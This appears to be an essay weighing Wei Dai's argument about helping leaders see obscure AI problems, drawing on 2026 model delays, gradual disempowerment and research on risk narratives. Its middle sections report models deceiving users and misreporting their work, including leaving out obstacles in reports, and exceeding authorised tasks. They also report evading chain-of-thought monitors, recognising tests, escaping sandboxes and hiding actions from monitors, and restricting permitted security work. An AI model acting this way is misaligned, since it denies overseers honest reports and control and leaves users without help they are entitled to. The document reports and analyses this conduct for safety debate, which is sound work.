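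Much of the disagreement may be about what leaders will understand without help. Many practical safety researchers expect AI's faults to become obvious as it improves, so they want solutions ready by then. Dai expects leaders to keep missing some of the philosophical problems. If the practical researchers are right, explaining problems early helps little, because leaders would notice them in time anyway.

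Some obscure problems may be unimportant. One sceptic suspected that researchers had neglected many of them for good reason and feared that Dai's argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai pointed to an earlier list of problems and to a philosopher who thought they were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. That reply is better evidence that the problems are neglected than that they are important. A more useful test is whether someone can explain, step by step, how a problem would lead to catastrophe. Manipulation by AI passes this test easily, but another item on Dai's list, the possibility of influencing much larger universes than our own, is harder to connect to a disaster we need to prevent soon.

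### Whether leaders hold back

Dai's argument fails if leaders release AI regardless of the problems they can see. A commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. In reply to a similar objection, Dai said his reasoning would still apply to any problems that do make leaders wait. That keeps the argument valid, but it may apply to few problems.

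One test case is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a competing model the same day.

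The decision supports Dai's first premise, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over problems it could see. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so the company had commercial reasons to wait. It might be less willing to delay a release over a flaw that customers would never notice. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training, so it did not give up development.

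Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that when the new model reports on its work, it is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it met. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause.

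This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from being released, although GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently does not need to solve every visible problem completely before releasing a model. It can also restrict a model instead of delaying it. For example, it tightened the limits on high-risk cybersecurity requests, which made GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

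Visible problems can also become hard to see again. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi predicts that such monitoring will soon be of little value in the cases where it matters most. If so, leaders might release a model because its test results look good, even though they understand the general problem well.

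OpenAI's 11-day training pause fits Dai's argument more closely, because the company had no further reason to wait once it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how agents had reached the live internet and communicated across isolation boundaries.

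Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is evidence against the premise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Leaders may therefore see a problem clearly and still continue development because they expect a rival to. However, Anthropic may still choose to pause without having promised to.

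Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November the company postponed the early training of its next model from that month to January, which gave it six more weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the six-week delay a precaution, not a response to a particular risk.

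Dai's argument applies less well to such a delay, because solving a visible problem would not necessarily shorten it. The same is true of the legislated speed limits that Amodei (2026) calls for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If the law prevented the company in the earlier example from releasing its model before year five, outside help with the visible problem would no longer reduce the chance of a good outcome. That chance would stay at 50% for a company that would have waited, and rise from 18% to 50% for one that would not.

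A critic may still doubt that companies will delay for long enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's standards remain far too low and that its attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, which is little time to solve an obscure problem. Unless leaders become much more patient, solving a visible problem will rarely shorten a delay by much.

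### If AI systems do as they are told

Making AI obedient would leave many problems unsolved. Dickens (2025), in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment and moral error, among others. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* likewise argues that much could still go wrong if people keep control of AI.

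In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture also depends on people to create ideas and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

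Each step could seem sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that refuses to use AI may fall behind its rivals. The changes could also reinforce one another. Suppose a government that once raised most of its revenue from taxes on wages now raises it from a few companies that own the AI. Those companies can demand favourable laws, while people without jobs cannot pressure anyone by striking. They may still have the vote, but politicians have much less reason to listen to them between elections.

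Power could also become concentrated in a few people. Dai's list includes the danger that AI will make coordination so easy that large organisations keep growing and accumulating resources. Solving the visible problem of disobedient AI could directly increase this less visible risk. A general who plans a coup today needs thousands of soldiers, many of whom may refuse to take part. Machines that always followed his orders would remove that obstacle.

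People disagree about how obscure these dangers are. A commenter on Dai's first post observed that gradual disempowerment seems obvious to some people, while others consider it a non-issue if developers can keep AI aligned and under control. The risk of AI takeover partly masks both dangers, but if the chance of a takeover is 30%, preventing them is still worth 70% of what it would be worth without that risk.

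The main argument for leaving these problems until later is that better AI could help solve them. Another commenter thought that some philosophical problems matter only when AI is extremely capable, so people could leave them to AI systems they have already aligned. Early researchers may also misjudge what the problems will look like, as Ord warned about other distant risks. Dickens doubts that research is the right response to post-alignment problems. If that doubt is correct, there is also less reason to start more research now.

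Waiting is safe only if people will still be able to correct their mistakes. One of Dai's critics suggested building an AI that accepts correction and settling the philosophical questions later. After Dai replied, the critic agreed that someone would have to decide when and how to correct the AI, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

The best candidates for early work are therefore problems that would take away people's power to act later, such as gradual disempowerment and concentration of power. Workers, voters and soldiers can still demand legal protection while governments and companies depend on them, but they may have little to bargain with once AI has replaced them. A theory of what we owe to beings in other universes can probably wait, as long as nobody makes an irreversible decision that depends on it.

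### Whether concern about one risk displaces another

Explaining distant dangers could draw attention away from the harm that AI already does. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it concentrated on hypothetical risks and ignored present harms such as the exploitation of workers. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that talk of human extinction suits technology companies and hinders the regulation of current harms.

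Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Experiments of this size should reveal any large distraction effect. For example, a study with 900 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, smaller than what researchers usually call a small effect.

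This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk, at least just after reading a few headlines, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make obscure problems better known. But the critics are mainly concerned about policy. Parliaments have time for only a few bills and regulators can investigate only so many companies, so they have to choose between risks in a way that survey participants don't. To find out whether existential risk has displaced other policy work, researchers would need to follow legislation, budgets and enforcement over several years.
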